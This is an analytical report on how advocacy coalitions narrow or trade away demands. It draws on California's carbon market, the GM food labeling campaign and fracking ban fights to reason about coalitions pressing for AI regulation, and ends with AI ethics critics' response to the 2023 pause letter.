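In 2017, California's legislature passed AB 398, which extended the state's carbon market to 2030. *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* (Hernandez-Cortes and Meng, 2020) reports that objections on behalf of neighborhoods near polluting plants nearly stopped the extension. The legislature also passed a companion law, AB 617, to monitor and reduce air pollution in the worst-affected communities. But AB 398 barred regional air districts from setting their own carbon dioxide limits on plants covered by the market, which removed one of the few tools that could have forced a cut at a particular refinery. It also told the state air board to treat every industry as though it were at the highest risk of leaving the state, which supported generous free allowances.

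In September 2025 the California legislature extended the program again, to 2045. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) reported two changes that critics of the market could welcome. For each offset a company uses, the board must now remove an allowance from the following year's supply. From 2031 the board must also stop assuming the highest risk for every industry, which could reduce the free allowances. The legislature committed $250 million a year to community air protection, according to Newsday (2025). NRDC welcomed the extension, but the California Environmental Justice Alliance and other justice groups said that the state's leaders had "gutted basic public health and safety protections" that year. The same legislative package sped up permits for oil production in Kern County.

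The board's new rules, approved in May 2026, were worse for both sides. They created a separate pool of free permits, worth up to $4 billion, for polluters that promise to invest in cleaner technology. State analysts expected annual auction revenue to fall by about half, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *California's Carbon Market Changed This Year* (2026). Communities for a Better Environment, a justice group, sued in state court in July. It argues that the board failed to study whether the changes would raise greenhouse gas emissions, dirty the air near refineries and reduce the money for transit and housing, though it doesn't dispute the board's power to run a carbon market (Newton, 2026, *Environmental Justice Group Sues Over California's New Cap-and-Trade Rules*). In September, legislators recovered some of that money, $450 million for climate projects, in a deal with the governor (Yu,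 2026, *In standoff with Newsom, California Democrats claw back $450 million*).

Justice advocates sued in 2009 to stop the market, and by 2026 one of their groups, Communities for a Better Environment, was defending the revenue from it. This looks a little like co-optation, because the money gave opponents a stake in the system, but the group had kept its original goal. It still said that relying on cap-and-trade alone would never be enough, and it was asking for less refinery pollution in the same lawsuit in which it defended the revenue.

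### Did the market make local air worse?

Cushing and colleagues compared the emissions of 322 regulated facilities in 2011 and 2012, before trading began, with their emissions from 2013 to 2015. Average in-state greenhouse gas emissions rose at 52 per cent of the facilities, and fine particle emissions rose at 51 per cent. The state's reported reduction came mainly from importing less high-carbon electricity. Neighborhoods where emissions from nearby facilities rose typically had a higher share of people of color (79 per cent) than those where emissions fell (68 per cent).

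A before-and-after comparison can't show that the market caused any of this. California's economy was growing, and emissions might have risen further without a cap. The researchers called their results preliminary. The 52 to 48 split is also close to even, so the difference between neighborhoods is the more worrying finding.

Hernandez-Cortes and Meng tried to isolate the market's effect by comparing facilities that have to take part, which emit at least 25,000 tons a year, with smaller ones that also report their emissions. They looked at how pollution changed at both groups from 2008 to 2017 and used a weather model to trace where it went, since the people who breathe it may live many miles downwind. They then measured the gap in exposure between communities that state law defines as disadvantaged and everyone else. In the 2020 version of the study, the gap had been widening before 2013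 and then fell by 21 to 30 per cent because of the market.

In a narrower version published in 2023, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng estimated that the program cut emissions of greenhouse gases, particles and nitrogen oxides by 3 to 9 per cent a year from 2012 to 2017 at industrial facilities that only the carbon market regulated. They estimated that the exposure gap from these facilities shrank by 6 to 10 per cent a year. In the earlier version, the effect was smaller and less certain when they used simpler measures of exposure, such as a circle drawn around each plant.

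*Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing* (2023) objects that the narrower sample leaves out refineries and power plants, which account for three-quarters of the emissions under the program. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng excluded them because other rules also affect those industries. The critics reply that those rules would have lowered emissions and so can't explain increases. They list two gas-fired power plants and three refineries where carbon emissions rose sharply. People of color make up 58 to 88 per cent of the population around each, and all five facilities also emitted more of at least one major local pollutant.

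Both findings can be true, because the market probably reduced pollution and the gap in exposure at the factories where its effect is easiest to isolate, while some of the largest polluters emitted more. People who live beside one of those refineries don't benefit when cement plants and food factories pollute less on average. The justice groups' broader fear, that trading would worsen the inequality in general, is less well supported than it was in 2018.

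Neither study tests the policy the groups wanted, which was cuts at the plants themselves. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng compare the market with an estimate of what would have happened without it. A market can improve the air in poor neighborhoods and still improve it less than a limit on each refinery would.

### Which partner gives way

People near a refinery can smell the pollution, while much of the damage from climate change is decades away. The law still put the global goal first, which counts against the idea that present harms always crowd out distant ones in a coalition. The climate organizations had more money and lobbyists, and the outcome was closer to what they wanted. This suggests that the weaker partner's goal gives way, whichever harm is nearer.

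But the companies' preferences may matter just as much. Trading was cheaper for industry than limits on every plant, and refineries would have fought such limits even if every climate organization had demanded them. Bargaining strength also depends on where the decision is made. Justice groups had little success in California's courts and could win only side payments from its legislature. But in Washington State, where a ballot measure needed volunteers and votes, the economists' initiative went ahead without their support and lost badly.

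The justice groups refused to endorse the deals and kept their demand, so this is not a case of absorption either. Their experience is better evidence of what happens to a demand when stronger allies settle without it.

Either side could be the weaker one in the AI coalitions. Extinction-focused groups resemble the climate organizations in their expert staff, large donors and concern with a global harm. Parents and data-center opponents resemble the justice groups, but they have more supporters than the extinction-focused groups. If lobbyists settle an AI law in private, the extinction-focused groups may trade away their allies' demands. The coalition is more likely to drop the demand for a pause in AI development when a campaign depends on crowds or ballots.

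Two differences make the case a poor guide to what AI coalitions can agree on. First, the same plants emit carbon dioxide and soot, so a limit on each plant would have served both climate and environmental justice groups. In an AI coalition, a data-center moratorium would serve both partners to some extent, but chatbot rules for minors would not. Second, a carbon market raises billions of dollars, which California used to keep an unhappy partner at least partly interested in the program. A pause on frontier AI raises no money, so its supporters would have to offer their allies something else, such as staff, lawyers or support for the allies' own bills.

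## How did the campaign against genetically modified food narrow to labels?

Unlike California's justice groups, who kept asking for cleaner industrial plants while others settled without them, American opponents of genetically modified (GM) food changed their own demand. In the late 1990s many of them wanted a ban on GM crops, whose DNA scientists alter in the laboratory, for example so that soybeans survive weedkiller. By 2012 their biggest campaigns asked only that food companies disclose GM ingredients on the package. The equivalent for AI would be moving down the ladder of demands from a ban to disclosure.

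### From a ban to a label

In July 1998, about 200 people met in St. Louis, home of the seed company Monsanto, and agreed by acclamation to demand a ban on the genetic engineering of plants and animals, according to a history by the campaigner Brian Tokar (Institute for Social Ecology website, 2001). In Britain, 29 groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, formed a campaign for a five-year freeze on commercial GM crops and imports, according to Times Higher Education. In November 1999, protesters dressed as GM vegetables rallied outside a Safeway in Washington to press the chain to stop selling all GM products (Knight, 1999).

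National organizations made more conditional demands. In April 2000, six of them, led by NRDC, petitioned the U.S. Department of Agriculture to stop approving engineered crops that might harm insects or breed with wild relatives until it required proper field tests (NRDC, 2000). Two years later, a coalition of seven groups said companies should not sell GM food unless independent tests found it harmless, labels identified it, and its makers took responsibility for any harm (Genetically Engineered Food Alert, *Call to Action Signers*, 2002). Within ten years, two of the seven, the Center for Food Safety and the Organic Consumers Association, were leading campaigns for labels alone.

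Tokar anticipated the narrowing to labels in 2001. He wrote that some opponents already thought labeling was the most realistic demand, while others called it a halfway measure that would do little for the environment, farmers or poor families with few choices about food. Activists feared that national organizations would accept a weak compromise on labels.

Tokar had in mind the precedent of a 1994 Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a genetically engineered growth hormone. When industry sued, staff at farm and consumer groups quietly supported looser rules, and the state's attorney general defended the law only on the ground that consumers wanted the information, leaving out public health. A federal appeals court struck the law down, and Tokar thought the narrow defense had made that possible.

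### Why campaigners chose labels

A label was easier to argue for than a ban because campaigners could appeal to a "right to know" without proving that the food was dangerous. They were losing the scientific dispute. The Food and Drug Administration had held since 1992 that GM foods as a class posed no greater risk than others, and in 2000 a federal court upheld its refusal to require labels.

Labeling also polled well. The Center for Food Safety puts support for it at over 90 per cent. But that support was shallow. When pollsters asked an open question about what else people wanted on food labels, fewer than 2 per cent mentioned genetic modification. In Oregon, a labeling measure led by 54 per cent to 16 in August 2014, but by only 44 to 43 in late October, after the advertising had started.

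Organic food companies also had a financial interest in labels. In 1998, after more than 275,000 people wrote to object, the USDA agreed to keep engineered ingredients out of food sold as organic. Labels on engineered food would therefore give organic food free advertising. The companies that joined the ballot campaigns included Nature's Path, Lundberg Family Farms and Dr. Bronner's, a soap maker that became the largest donor in Washington State. A critic at the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank, called such donors "fear profiteers".

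The donors' interest doesn't prove that they changed anyone's goal, since some campaigners preferred labels before the money arrived. But labeling suited companies that sell organic food better than farmers who grow it, because labels don't stop pollen from GM crops reaching organic fields. In Common Dreams (2014), Ronnie Cummins, director of the Organic Consumers Association, cited a survey in which a third of organic farmers reported contamination from nearby GM crops.

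The industry was also divided. Several well-known organic brands belonged to multinationals that paid to defeat the California measure, and Cummins's group called for a boycott of brands owned by ten of those companies, according to its announcement in Common Dreams (2012).

### Four ballot measures

Members of Congress had introduced bills to require labels since 2000, but none had reached a floor vote in either house. Campaigners turned to the states, where volunteers could put the question to voters directly.

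| State measure | Votes for | Votes against | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Measure 27 (2002) | 371,851 | 886,806 | 29.5% |
| California Proposition 37 (2012) | 6,088,713 | 6,442,370 | 48.6% |
| Washington I-522 (2013) | 857,511 | 895,557 | 48.9% |
| Oregon Measure 92 (2014) | 752,737 | 753,574 | 49.97% |

All four ballot measures lost, the last by 837 votes. Opponents of Proposition 37 raised $46 million, and supporters raised $9.2 million. In Washington, opponents had raised about $21 million by late October, and supporters less than $7 million. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group, broke the state's campaign-finance law during the campaign. In 2022, under a new name, it apologized and paid $9 million to settle the case.

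Near-misses like these keep a campaign going. Members could see that labels were within reach, and nobody could have told them the same about a national ban. The near-misses also gave campaigners a reason to keep quiet about wanting a ban. In *The Politics of Genetic Engineering*, Meadow listed a "slippery slope to a full ban" among the reasons voters gave for opposing label measures. Gary Hirshberg, the founder of the yogurt company Stonyfield and a leader of the Just Label It campaign, said repeatedly that the campaign was "not an anti-GMO effort" (GMO stands for genetically modified organism). The Genetic Literacy Project, which defends crop biotechnology, argued in *Anti-GMO ‘Big Lie’* (2014) that he was hiding his real aim.

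### Vermont's law and the federal override

The campaign had more success with legislatures than with voters. Connecticut passed a labeling law in 2013, but it would take effect only after four other northeastern states, including one bordering Connecticut, had passed similar laws. Maine also passed a labeling law. Vermont's Act 120, signed in May 2014, had no such condition and required packaged food made with GM ingredients to carry words such as "produced with genetic engineering" from 1 July 2016.

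Printing separate packages for a state as small as Vermont would have been inconvenient, so General Mills, Mars and several other large companies announced that they would label their products nationwide. The industry had meanwhile been lobbying Congress to bar states from requiring labels.

Congress passed a national labeling law for genetically modified (GM) food in July 2016, and President Obama signed it on the 29th, four weeks after Vermont's labeling law took effect. Judge Collins (2025) sets out its terms in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*. The law required a national disclosure standard and barred states from imposing labeling rules that differed from it. The AI industry's critics now fear a similar override of state AI laws. Manufacturers could choose between words, a symbol and a digital link such as a QR code, which a shopper must scan with a phone. The USDA could not order a recall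 of food that lacked the disclosure. Restaurants were exempt, and so was meat from animals raised on GM feed if the feed was the only reason to label it.

The campaign split over whether to accept the bill. The Organic Trade Association supported it, and it also let certified organic producers describe their food as non-GMO without further proof. Hirshberg welcomed a mandatory system that would cover more food than Vermont's law, though he regretted that many shoppers would have to rely on smartphones. Opponents called the bill the DARK Act ("Deny Americans the Right to Know"), a name they had given an earlier bill. Protesters from the Organic Consumers Association threw more than $2,000 in banknotes onto the Senate floor. Dr. Bronner's resigned from the trade association and accused it of betraying the movement.

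Each side had a reasonable case. Just Label It had asked for mandatory national disclosure, and the bill required it. But the bill would also replace the plain label that its opponents had won in Vermont with a code that many people would never scan. The organic companies kept their gains from the bill whichever side was right, so their judgment of it is less persuasive than Hirshberg's list of its merits and faults.

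The USDA then weakened the standard. Its 2018 rule required the unfamiliar word "bioengineered" and exempted food in which tests could no longer detect modified genetic material. The exemption covered most refined oils and sugars, which account for about 70 per cent of GM food ingredients, according to the Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026). The department kept QR codes although its own study had found they would not give shoppers adequate access to the information.

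The Center for Food Safety sued the USDA in 2020 on behalf of retailers and campaign groups. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the department had been wrong to exempt refined foods as a category and ordered the lower court to strike down the rules on QR codes and text messages. The Ninth Circuit let the department keep the word "bioengineered". In August 2026 the lower court voided the exemption and both digital options, effective 1 January 2028, according to Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes*. The USDA had asked for a 2029 deadline. Zimmerman (2026), in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, expects the change to reach chips and sodas.

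The campaigners who opposed the law have improved it by suing under it. Shoppers will have waited more than eleven years after Vermont's label appeared to get a similar one.

### What the labels did

Many campaigners expected labels to drive GM crops off the market, and they cited Europe as evidence. The European Union required labels on GM food from 1997. Under pressure from activists, supermarkets and food companies pledged to avoid GM ingredients, and almost no GM food reached the shelves. Meat, eggs and milk from animals raised on GM feed did not need labels, and Europe kept importing billions of dollars' worth of that feed. Cummins took the contrast as proof that labels had kept GM food out of stores. The argument is good, but shoppers care more about what they eat than about what a cow ate, and Europe also stopped approving new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Pew Charitable Trusts'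 *A Fight Over Food Labels in California* (2012) reported that American companies already changed their recipes for Europe to avoid the label.

The response in the United States was milder. General Mills had removed GM ingredients from its original Cheerios in 2014, and Hershey switched its best-known chocolates from beet sugar to cane sugar. Beet sugar in the United States comes mostly from GM beets. Colin Carter and Aleks Schaefer (2019) found that Vermont's labeling law pushed the price of beet sugar below that of cane sugar, although the two are chemically almost identical. But most large manufacturers added the label without changing their recipes.

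Aaron Adalja and colleagues (2023), in *GMO and Non-GMO Labeling Effects*, used store sales data and found that the political fight over labels affected shoppers more than the labels did. At least 36 per cent of the uptake of new non-GMO products was due to differences in consumer awareness that came from legislative activity, including in states that never passed a law. Vermont's mandatory label produced no further change in demand for GM or non-GM products.

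Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) compared surveys in Vermont with surveys in the rest of the country, before and after the labels appeared, and found that opposition to GM food fell by 19 per cent in Vermont relative to elsewhere. That drop would have dismayed Cummins, and it may have happened because a plain label reassured people that nobody was hiding anything. The study measured attitudes in one small state over a short period, so it can't show that labels would have the same effect everywhere, but it doesn't support the theory that they scare people off.

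The 2028 rules may test this on a larger scale. According to BakeryAndSnacks' *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028* (2026), most food products will soon carry the disclosure. A disclosure that common is hard for shoppers to act on, except by buying organic.

### Was it goal displacement?

For Hirshberg, if his public statements are accurate, it wasn't. He asked for disclosure and got a flawed version of it.

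Cummins never hid his aim. In *Monsanto Nation* (2011), published in Common Dreams, he wrote that mandatory labels "will cripple the industry". Andrew Kimbrell, the director of the Center for Food Safety, reportedly said, "If we have it labeled, then we can organize people not to buy it." The New England Skeptical Society (2016) reprinted that remark from a collection made by opponents of labeling, who had every reason to pick the most revealing quotations, but it matches what Cummins published under his own name. Both men saw labels as a means of getting rid of GM crops, so campaigning for labels did not change their goal.

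But a means can become the goal, as rules did in Merton's account. Cummins wrote in 2014 that labels would work as he hoped only if they covered meat, eggs and dairy from animals fed GM crops. Yet his group's fund had given more than $1 million to pass Proposition 37, which exempted those products. He could answer that the measure was a first step. The federal law then made the next step much harder, because states can no longer add requirements that Congress left out.

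The test of money and staff time gives a mixed result. The Center for Food Safety spent years suing over labels, but it also challenged the approval of GM alfalfa, sugar beets and salmon in court. Local campaigners also kept pushing for bans, and by 2014 six counties in California, Washington and Hawaii had prohibited GM crops. But the national campaigns that reached most voters had largely dropped the call for a ban. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, and by Cummins's count in 2014 the crops covered 169 million acres, almost half of the country's cultivated land.

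The focus on labels was not responsible for all of that growth. Congress wouldn't vote on a label, so it was never going to vote for a ban, and the scientific case for a ban was weak. The more likely harm is that campaigners worked for twenty years on labels that turned out to have very little effect.

Disclosure would give an extinction-focused group even less leverage than labels gave the food campaign. A shopper who reads "bioengineered" on a box can choose not to buy it, but someone who dislikes a laboratory's safety plan can't escape the risk by avoiding its model, since a superintelligence would endanger nonusers as much as customers. Publishing the plan would help only if a regulator or legislature then acted on it, so the group would still need to win the demand it had set aside.

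## Why did national groups split between banning and regulating fracking?

The campaign against GM food gradually gave up its demand for a ban, but opponents of fracking disagreed about a ban almost from the start. Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, means pumping water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. Together with horizontal drilling, it raised shale gas from 2 per cent of the American gas supply in 2001 to about 30 per cent in 2012. Many people near the wells complained about their water, the air and the truck traffic, and wanted the drilling to stop. National environmental organizations also had to consider how replacing coal with gas would affect the climate.

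### Rules or a ban

The Environmental Defense Fund wanted strict rules. Its president, Fred Krupp (2012), argued in *Finding the right balance on natural gas* that burning gas releases less carbon dioxide than burning coal, and that gas plants could back up wind and solar power until storage became affordable. Leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, could undo gas's advantage over coal, so he wanted limits on them. He also wanted standards for wells and wastewater, and disclosure of the chemicals used. In August 2012 the Environmental Defense Fund (2012) announced a three-year, $6 million grant from Bloomberg Philanthropies to work for such rules in the 14 states with 85 per cent of the country's unconventional gas.

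In March 2011, Food & Water Watch, which now organizes residents against data centers, became the first national environmental organization to call for a ban on fracking. According to *People Power VS Fracking*, the group's own history of the campaign, communities already living with drilling had convinced it that no regulation could make fracking safe. It also thought an industry would be easier to stop before it started than to restrain afterward. In Common Dreams (2012), the group argued that cheap gas took investment away from renewable energy, that new wells and pipelines would commit the country to fifty more years of fracking, and that weak laws would make strong ones harder to pass.

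Evidence about energy gave some support to both sides. Wind's share of new generating capacity fell from about 42 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 25 per cent in 2010, then recovered to 32 per cent in 2011. Mark Brownstein (2013), a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, told a Senate committee in his *Statement for the Record* that cheap gas was one reason developers were withdrawing plans for coal plants. Cheap gas can undercut both wind and coal, and its net effect on the climate depended partly on how much methane leaked, which the fund was still trying to measure. But measurements could not show whether a weak law helps or hinders a stronger one, which extinction-focused groups also disagree about.

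In the winter of 2012–13, Food & Water Watch helped launch Americans Against Fracking, a coalition for a national ban. Early in 2013, more than 8,000 people phoned the White House to ask President Obama to ban fracking and exports of liquefied natural gas, according to *Broad-based coalition calls on the Obama administration to stand up for Americans*, a press release reposted by Eurochicago.

In March 2013 the Environmental Defense Fund joined gas companies in founding the Center for Sustainable Shale Development, which would certify drillers that met 15 standards. WaterTech Online's *Diverse stakeholders align to establish shale development certification standards* lists Chevron, Shell, CONSOL Energy, EQT, five environmental groups and two foundations as the founders. Brownstein told the Senate that the center was meant to complement regulation and could not replace it.

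Other environmental groups protested in May. In their letter to Krupp, which Earthworks' *A joint letter castigating EDF* reproduces, they complained that the standards let drillers store waste fluid in open pits and keep some chemicals secret. They too wanted regulation, and asked for an end to the industry's exemptions from federal clean air and water laws, but they objected to voluntary standards that companies had helped to write.

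All four gas companies had seats on the 12-member board of the Center for Responsible Shale Development, but only three of the five environmental groups did, according to *How the oil and gas industry runs the show*, a report by the Public Accountability Initiative, a watchdog critical of the center. Both founding foundations and one of the environmental groups had withdrawn by mid-2014. The center certified four companies, according to *Center for Responsible Shale Development has NOT Folded Its Tent* (2018) in Marcellus Drilling News, a pro-drilling newsletter that blamed hostile environmentalists for the center's troubles. All four were founders, so the partnership brought no outside driller up to its standards.

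### The Sierra Club and Chesapeake

The Sierra Club, one of the country's oldest environmental organizations, changed its position on gas. It had run its Beyond Coal campaign since 2002, which eventually helped stop more than 160 proposed coal plants, and its board decided that gas might be a necessary substitute for coal while renewable energy grew. From 2007 the club received more than $26 million from people or subsidiaries connected with Chesapeake Energy, one of the largest gas companies, according to the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, an account by its executive director, Michael Brune. Bryan Walsh (2012), who broke the story in TIME, reported that most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon.

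Meanwhile, members in New York were learning about fracking for themselves. Chris Burger (2012), a leader of the state chapter's gas drilling task force, recounts in *Fracking* that the chapter called for a ban in October 2009. The national organization replied that the resolution conflicted with club policy, and its representatives told chapter members at a meeting not to speak about it publicly. In November the chapter sent a delegation to San Francisco, which found that most of the national board knew very little about fracking.

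Brune became executive director of the Sierra Club in March 2010 and met the New York and Pennsylvania delegates within two days. The club stopped describing gas as a "bridge" fuel, and in August its board ended the donations. Walsh reported that it also turned down another $30 million in promised gifts. The public learned of the money only in February 2012. The club still did not call for a national ban. It opposed drilling that posed unacceptable risks and left its chapters to seek either tougher rules or a suspension.

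It is hard to say how much the money mattered. The coal campaign was five years old when the donations began, and the board had its own reasons for preferring gas. Brune also ended the donations 18 months before anyone outside knew about them. But a board with $26 million at stake had little reason to examine its chapters' reports closely, and the order to keep quiet about the ban comes close to absorption under the fourth test, which is whether a group still states its demand in public. The arrangement helped the club's main goal of closing coal plants, while the local chapter's demand had to wait, much as California's refinery neighbors did.

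Because the chapter's members belonged to the national organization, they could demand a hearing from its director, which an outside ally could not do. Similarly, a parents' group that makes a deal does not have to give its extinction-focused partner a hearing.

### New York's ban

New York's ban campaign benefited from a delay it had not caused. In 2008 the state legislature made permits for shale wells easier to obtain. Governor David Paterson signed the law but ordered a new environmental review, which Burger says the Sierra Club's chapter had requested. No large-scale fracking could begin until the review was finished. Observers expected it to take about a year, but it took six.

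The biologist Sandra Steingraber used a $100,000 award from the Heinz Family Foundation to found New Yorkers Against Fracking, according to WNYC's *Fracking Fight Was Personal*. (A separate Heinz charity, the Heinz Endowments, was one of the two foundations behind the certification center in Pittsburgh.) The coalition grew to between 250 and 300 groups, by different counts, all of which supported a complete ban. Several national environmental organizations instead joined a state working group on regulations.

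At the end of 2012, the state published draft rules with a 30-day comment period over the holidays. Food & Water Watch recalls that the coalition asked its supporters for 30,000 comments and got 200,000. Protesters also followed Governor Andrew Cuomo to his public appearances for two years. On 17 December 2014, his health commissioner presented a review of the evidence and said he would not live in a community that allowed fracking. The environment commissioner then announced that he would prohibit it.

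Food & Water Watch's director wrote in Common Dreams (2014) that winning the ban showed the value of a clear, uncompromising demand, and criticized groups that had supported a moratorium and stronger regulations at the same time. According to Breaking Energy's *We Need Strong National Methane Rules. Here’s How We Get There* (2014), Krupp called the ban a vindication for communities hit hard by drilling, but thought it showed why the industry needed strong rules.

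### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois had no such review delaying drilling in 2013. NRDC was defending towns in five states, including New York and Illinois, that wanted to refuse fracking. But in Illinois it also joined the Sierra Club's state chapter and others in negotiating a statewide regulatory bill with the industry. Residents of southern Illinois, where the drilling would have taken place, protested at the Capitol for a moratorium. Legislators passed the bill by large majorities, and Governor Pat Quinn signed it in June 2013.

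The negotiators had reason to think that without a law, companies could frack under the old, weak rules. Delay left drilling legal in Illinois, while in New York it prevented drilling, so opponents there could refuse a compromise without allowing drilling to start.

Colorado already had a large oil and gas industry. In 2014 Jared Polis, a wealthy Democratic congressman, backed two ballot measures that would have kept new wells 2,000 feet from homes and given local governments more power over drilling. He withdrew both in August, in a deal under which Governor John Hickenlooper set up a task force. Polis had paid for much of the campaign, so it could not easily continue after he settled. The pause group in the invented example ran the same risk with its donor.

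Activists returned in 2018 with Proposition 112, which would have required new wells to be at least 2,500 feet from occupied buildings. The industry vastly outspent them, and about 55 per cent of voters rejected the measure. Polis, who was elected governor the same day, had also opposed it. In April 2019 he signed a law that required the state's oil and gas commission to put health and safety ahead of promoting production, and gave local governments more say over where companies could drill.

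| State | Industry when the fight began | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Almost no shale drilling | Legislature, on a negotiated bill | Regulatory law in 2013 |
| New York | No large-scale fracking; 92 wells proposed | Governor's agencies | Ban in 2014 |
| Colorado | Tens of thousands of oil and gas wells | Governor, then voters, then legislature | Deal in 2014, defeat in 2018, regulatory law in 2019 |

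Industry size separates Colorado from New York and Illinois, but it can't explain why New York banned fracking and Illinois didn't. The governors help explain that. Quinn of Illinois wanted the drilling jobs and signed the bill, while Cuomo of New York was undecided, hoped for higher office, and could stop fracking through his own departments without a vote in the legislature.

Uniting behind one demand probably mattered too, though these cases can't show how much. New York's coalition was united, but it also had the review, a persuadable governor and falling gas prices. Opponents in Illinois were divided, which let legislators say that environmentalists supported the bill. Colorado's campaigners never put a ban to the state's voters, and even a rule on drilling distances lost.

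The Illinois law unexpectedly left the state with almost no fracking, as in New York. The state issued its first permit for high-volume fracking in 2017, to a Kansas company that gave it up within months, complaining of costly and burdensome rules. Low prices were also part of the reason. Unlike a ban, the law still allowed companies to apply for permits if prices rose.

Working with politicians also brought the Environmental Defense Fund a success in Colorado. According to Aspen Public Radio's *Fracking*, the state was the first to directly regulate methane from oil and gas, and Governor Hickenlooper and Krupp had worked closely on the regulation. Hickenlooper opposed letting towns ban fracking.

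Groups seeking a pause on frontier AI face a situation more like that of fracking opponents in Illinois or Colorado than in New York. Development continues unless somebody stops it, so a group that holds out for a pause gets nothing while it waits.

### Which towns banned fracking

Before New York's ban, about 200 local governments in the state had passed their own bans or moratoria. *No Fracking Way!* (Vasi, Walker and colleagues, 2015), a sociological study, examined whether the documentary *Gasland* helped such measures spread. The 2010 film, by Josh Fox, showed people near gas wells setting fire to their tap water. The researchers tracked 3,322 municipalities in New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia from July 2010 to May 2013. Anti-fracking events became more likely in a community in the two months after a screening within five miles, and the effect was weaker over four months.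 Places with more of these events were more likely to pass a ban. Once the researchers took the events into account, the film's separate effect on bans was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that it worked by getting people organized.

Activists arranged many of the screenings, so they may have chosen towns that were about to mobilize anyway. Vasi and colleagues compared similar places with and without screenings and still found that screenings affected mobilization, though this comparison can't rule out every difference between the places. They also found that places with high unemployment were less likely to adopt bans.

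Between March 2010 and July 2013, 164 of New York's 994 towns and cities adopted a ban or moratorium on fracking. Fedor Dokshin (2016) found that adoption was most likely about 40 miles from the nearest well that a company had applied to drill. Of the 65 communities within ten miles of a proposed well, only three adopted a ban or moratorium.

Dokshin found that campaigns against fracking were about as likely to start near the proposed wells as 40 miles away, but those near the wells lost because landowners who hoped to lease their land organized too. In one heavily leased town, the typical supporter of fracking who spoke at public hearings owned about 87 acres, and the typical opponent owned fewer than three. People slightly farther away also feared pollution but had no prospect of royalties. Later, the Democratic share of the vote became a strong predictor of which places adopted bans, and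 bans spread to places where drilling was unlikely.

*No Fracking Way*, a study by the law scholar Caroline Cecot, counts more than a hundred "shale-rich" New York towns with bans or moratoria. Food & Water Watch says that by 2014 more than 60 per cent of the state's land above the Marcellus Shale, the main gas-bearing formation, was off-limits. These figures are less impressive than they sound because, although the Marcellus lies under much of upstate New York, Dokshin reports that it is deep enough to produce gas only near the Pennsylvania border.

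Drilling boomed across that border. *Frack Yes*, in *Contexts*, describes research by Colin Jerolmack and Edward Walker on a rural Pennsylvania community where residents welcomed drilling.

### Did regulation prevent bans?

Food & Water Watch feared that rules would make people feel the problem was solved. Maryland is the clearest evidence against this. Its outgoing governor proposed fracking regulations around the time of New York's ban. Campaigners then built a coalition of more than 170 organizations, including the Sierra Club's Maryland chapter, according to Food & Water Watch's *Maryland Bans Fracking* (2017). In April 2017 the state's Republican governor signed a ban.

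The states that banned fracking also had no fracking industry to close down. Vermont, the first to ban it, in 2012, had no shale gas, and Washington, which banned it in 2019, had very little prospect of any. Maryland's gas lay under its far west. In New York, companies had leased land and wanted to drill, but the state acted before production began.

So the evidence fits an explanation based on the industry's size better than the idea that regulation prevents bans. Food & Water Watch was right that an industry is easier to stop early, which makes a pause on frontier AI harder to win now that its developers are among the world's most valuable companies. Communities may find it easier to refuse data centers, particularly where few residents expect to benefit.

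Colorado offers the strongest evidence for the group's fear. The 2014 deal took a measure off the ballot, and four years later a stricter one failed against a well-funded industry. Nobody knows whether voters would have approved the earlier version. But in 2020 the commission that Polis's law had reformed required new wells to be at least 2,000 feet from homes, with exceptions, the same distance as in the measure he had withdrawn.

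California also regulated first. Its legislature passed a law on fracking in 2013, over the objections of groups that wanted a moratorium, and in 2024 the state formally stopped issuing permits. California is a major oil producer, so this comes closer than any other case to a ban on an established industry, but by 2024 fracking accounted for only about 2 per cent of the state's oil.

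## Why do many AI ethics advocates distrust campaigns about extinction?

Many AI ethics advocates, the researchers and campaigners who study harms such as biased software, surveillance and exploitative data work, think that campaigns about extinction draw attention away from those harms, help the AI companies, or rest on a fantasy. Opponents of fracking disagreed about how much to demand but agreed that the wells were dangerous, whereas critics of the AI companies often disagree about what the danger is. Present-harm groups take many of their arguments from AI ethics advocates, so an extinction-focused group that joins a present-harm coalition enters a dispute that began before most of its new partners took an interest in AI.

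### The reply to the pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training for six months on any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of ever larger language models, and the paper's authors were furious. One of them, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Another, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

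Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors replied to the AI pause letter on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that AI's harms are real and present and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. According to *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023), they attributed the letter's hypothetical risks to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism".

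Longtermism is the view that influencing the distant future is among the most important things anyone can do today. In an essay excerpted in Freethought Blogs' *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres traces it to a small group of theorists, mostly in Oxford, who think in billions and even trillions of years. In a passage reproduced by Axbom (2023), the DAIR reply associated the Future of Life Institute with hopes that "radically enhanced posthumans" will colonize space and create trillions of digital people. Critics find this view dangerous because anyone who counts those future people can conclude that a tiny change in the odds of extinction outweighs almost any harm to people alive now.

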